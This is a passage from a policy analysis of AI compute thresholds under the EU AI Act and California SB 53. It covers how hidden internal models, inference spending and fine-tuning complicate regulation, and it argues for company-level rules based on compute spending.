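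Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that a threshold needn't track a fixed level of danger if its purpose is to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They add that the Commission can designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. They consider inference by customers outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers.

This is a good defense of thresholds for public models, but it is weaker for hidden ones, because the Commission can't designate a model whose abilities it hasn't heard about. The reply about inference also assumes that the developer and the user are different. When a company runs 10,000 agents on its own unreleased model, it decides on both the training and the inference, so the law would not have to track a customer's choices.

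Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the lower threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. The Commission's evaluation unit would have had more than one person per model at the low end of that range, and about 56 models per person at the high end. But more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, since new models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP are more capable every year.

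Another option is a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. Hidden models would make this unreliable. If the largest public model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. But if a company had secretly trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold should be ten times higher, and the regulator would spend its time on models far behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues warn that a company could also influence the threshold by choosing when to reveal a large run.

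So far the Commission has not changed the 10²⁵ threshold. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models and that the set of covered models could change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an account of an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, still gives 10²⁵ after that summer's amendments, although the article requires the Commission to adjust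 the threshold when necessary.

Regulators could calibrate the threshold if companies disclosed the training compute of each strong model, including unreleased ones, and its results on the same dangerous-capability tests at stated inference budgets. Suppose that with $100 of inference per task, models start to pass a realistic hacking test at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. For that danger, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would be a little too low and California's too high. By Ord's rule, a budget of $10,000 per task would lower the training compute needed to pass to about 1.6 × 10²⁴, so both thresholds would be too high. A regulator would then have to decide how much money it expects an attacker to spend.

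Figures for training compute and inference compute are not much use to a regulator without each other. OpenAI gave the average inference compute behind its October results, but it doesn't appear to have published the model's training compute, so outsiders can't compare the model with a training-compute threshold. Even if they could, a regulator couldn't determine what the model could do from its training compute alone.

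Companies that notify the Commission already have to report their training compute to two significant figures and explain how they estimated it. The Commission could compare these figures with the test results it receives before release, without publishing the figures, to calibrate the compute threshold for public models. But if the strongest models stay inside companies as research prototypes, the Commission would lack the most informative data points.

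### Rules aimed at companies

Another response is to attach duties to the company instead of to each model. SB 53 already does this in part through its revenue test, which includes a developer's affiliates, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. A company that qualifies must publish a risk framework regardless of how its next model turns out. But many of the duties still concern frontier models, so a hidden model below 10²⁶ FLOP could fall outside them even at a covered company.

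A rule that covered all of a large company's AI work would avoid most of the counting problems. The regulator would not need to decide whether reinforcement learning attempts counted as training, which parent a model came from, or whether the ability came from 10,000 agents. It could ask about the company's strongest system. This approach suits hidden models well, because a regulator can identify a company with a huge computing budget much more easily than a prototype the company has never mentioned.

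Revenue is a poor test for deciding which companies face California's heaviest duties, though. A laboratory could raise $10 billion from investors, train a very powerful model and avoid those duties for as long as it kept the model hidden and sold nothing. Total spending on computation would be a better test, since a company has to pay for its chips whether or not it has customers. Regulators could also check the company's figure against records from its cloud providers and chip suppliers.

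Any test of size would miss small developers. A small company can fine-tune another developer's published model, usually with less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In the EU, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Most fine-tuning falls far below that threshold, and the company would be too small to be covered by a rule based on spending.

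California's legislature recognized this gap in *California SB 53* (2025), writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also come to pose a significant catastrophic risk and that this might require further legislation. Regulators are more likely to find those models by testing what is publicly available than by measuring compute. They can't rely on such testing for the largest companies, because the models that matter most may not be publicly available.
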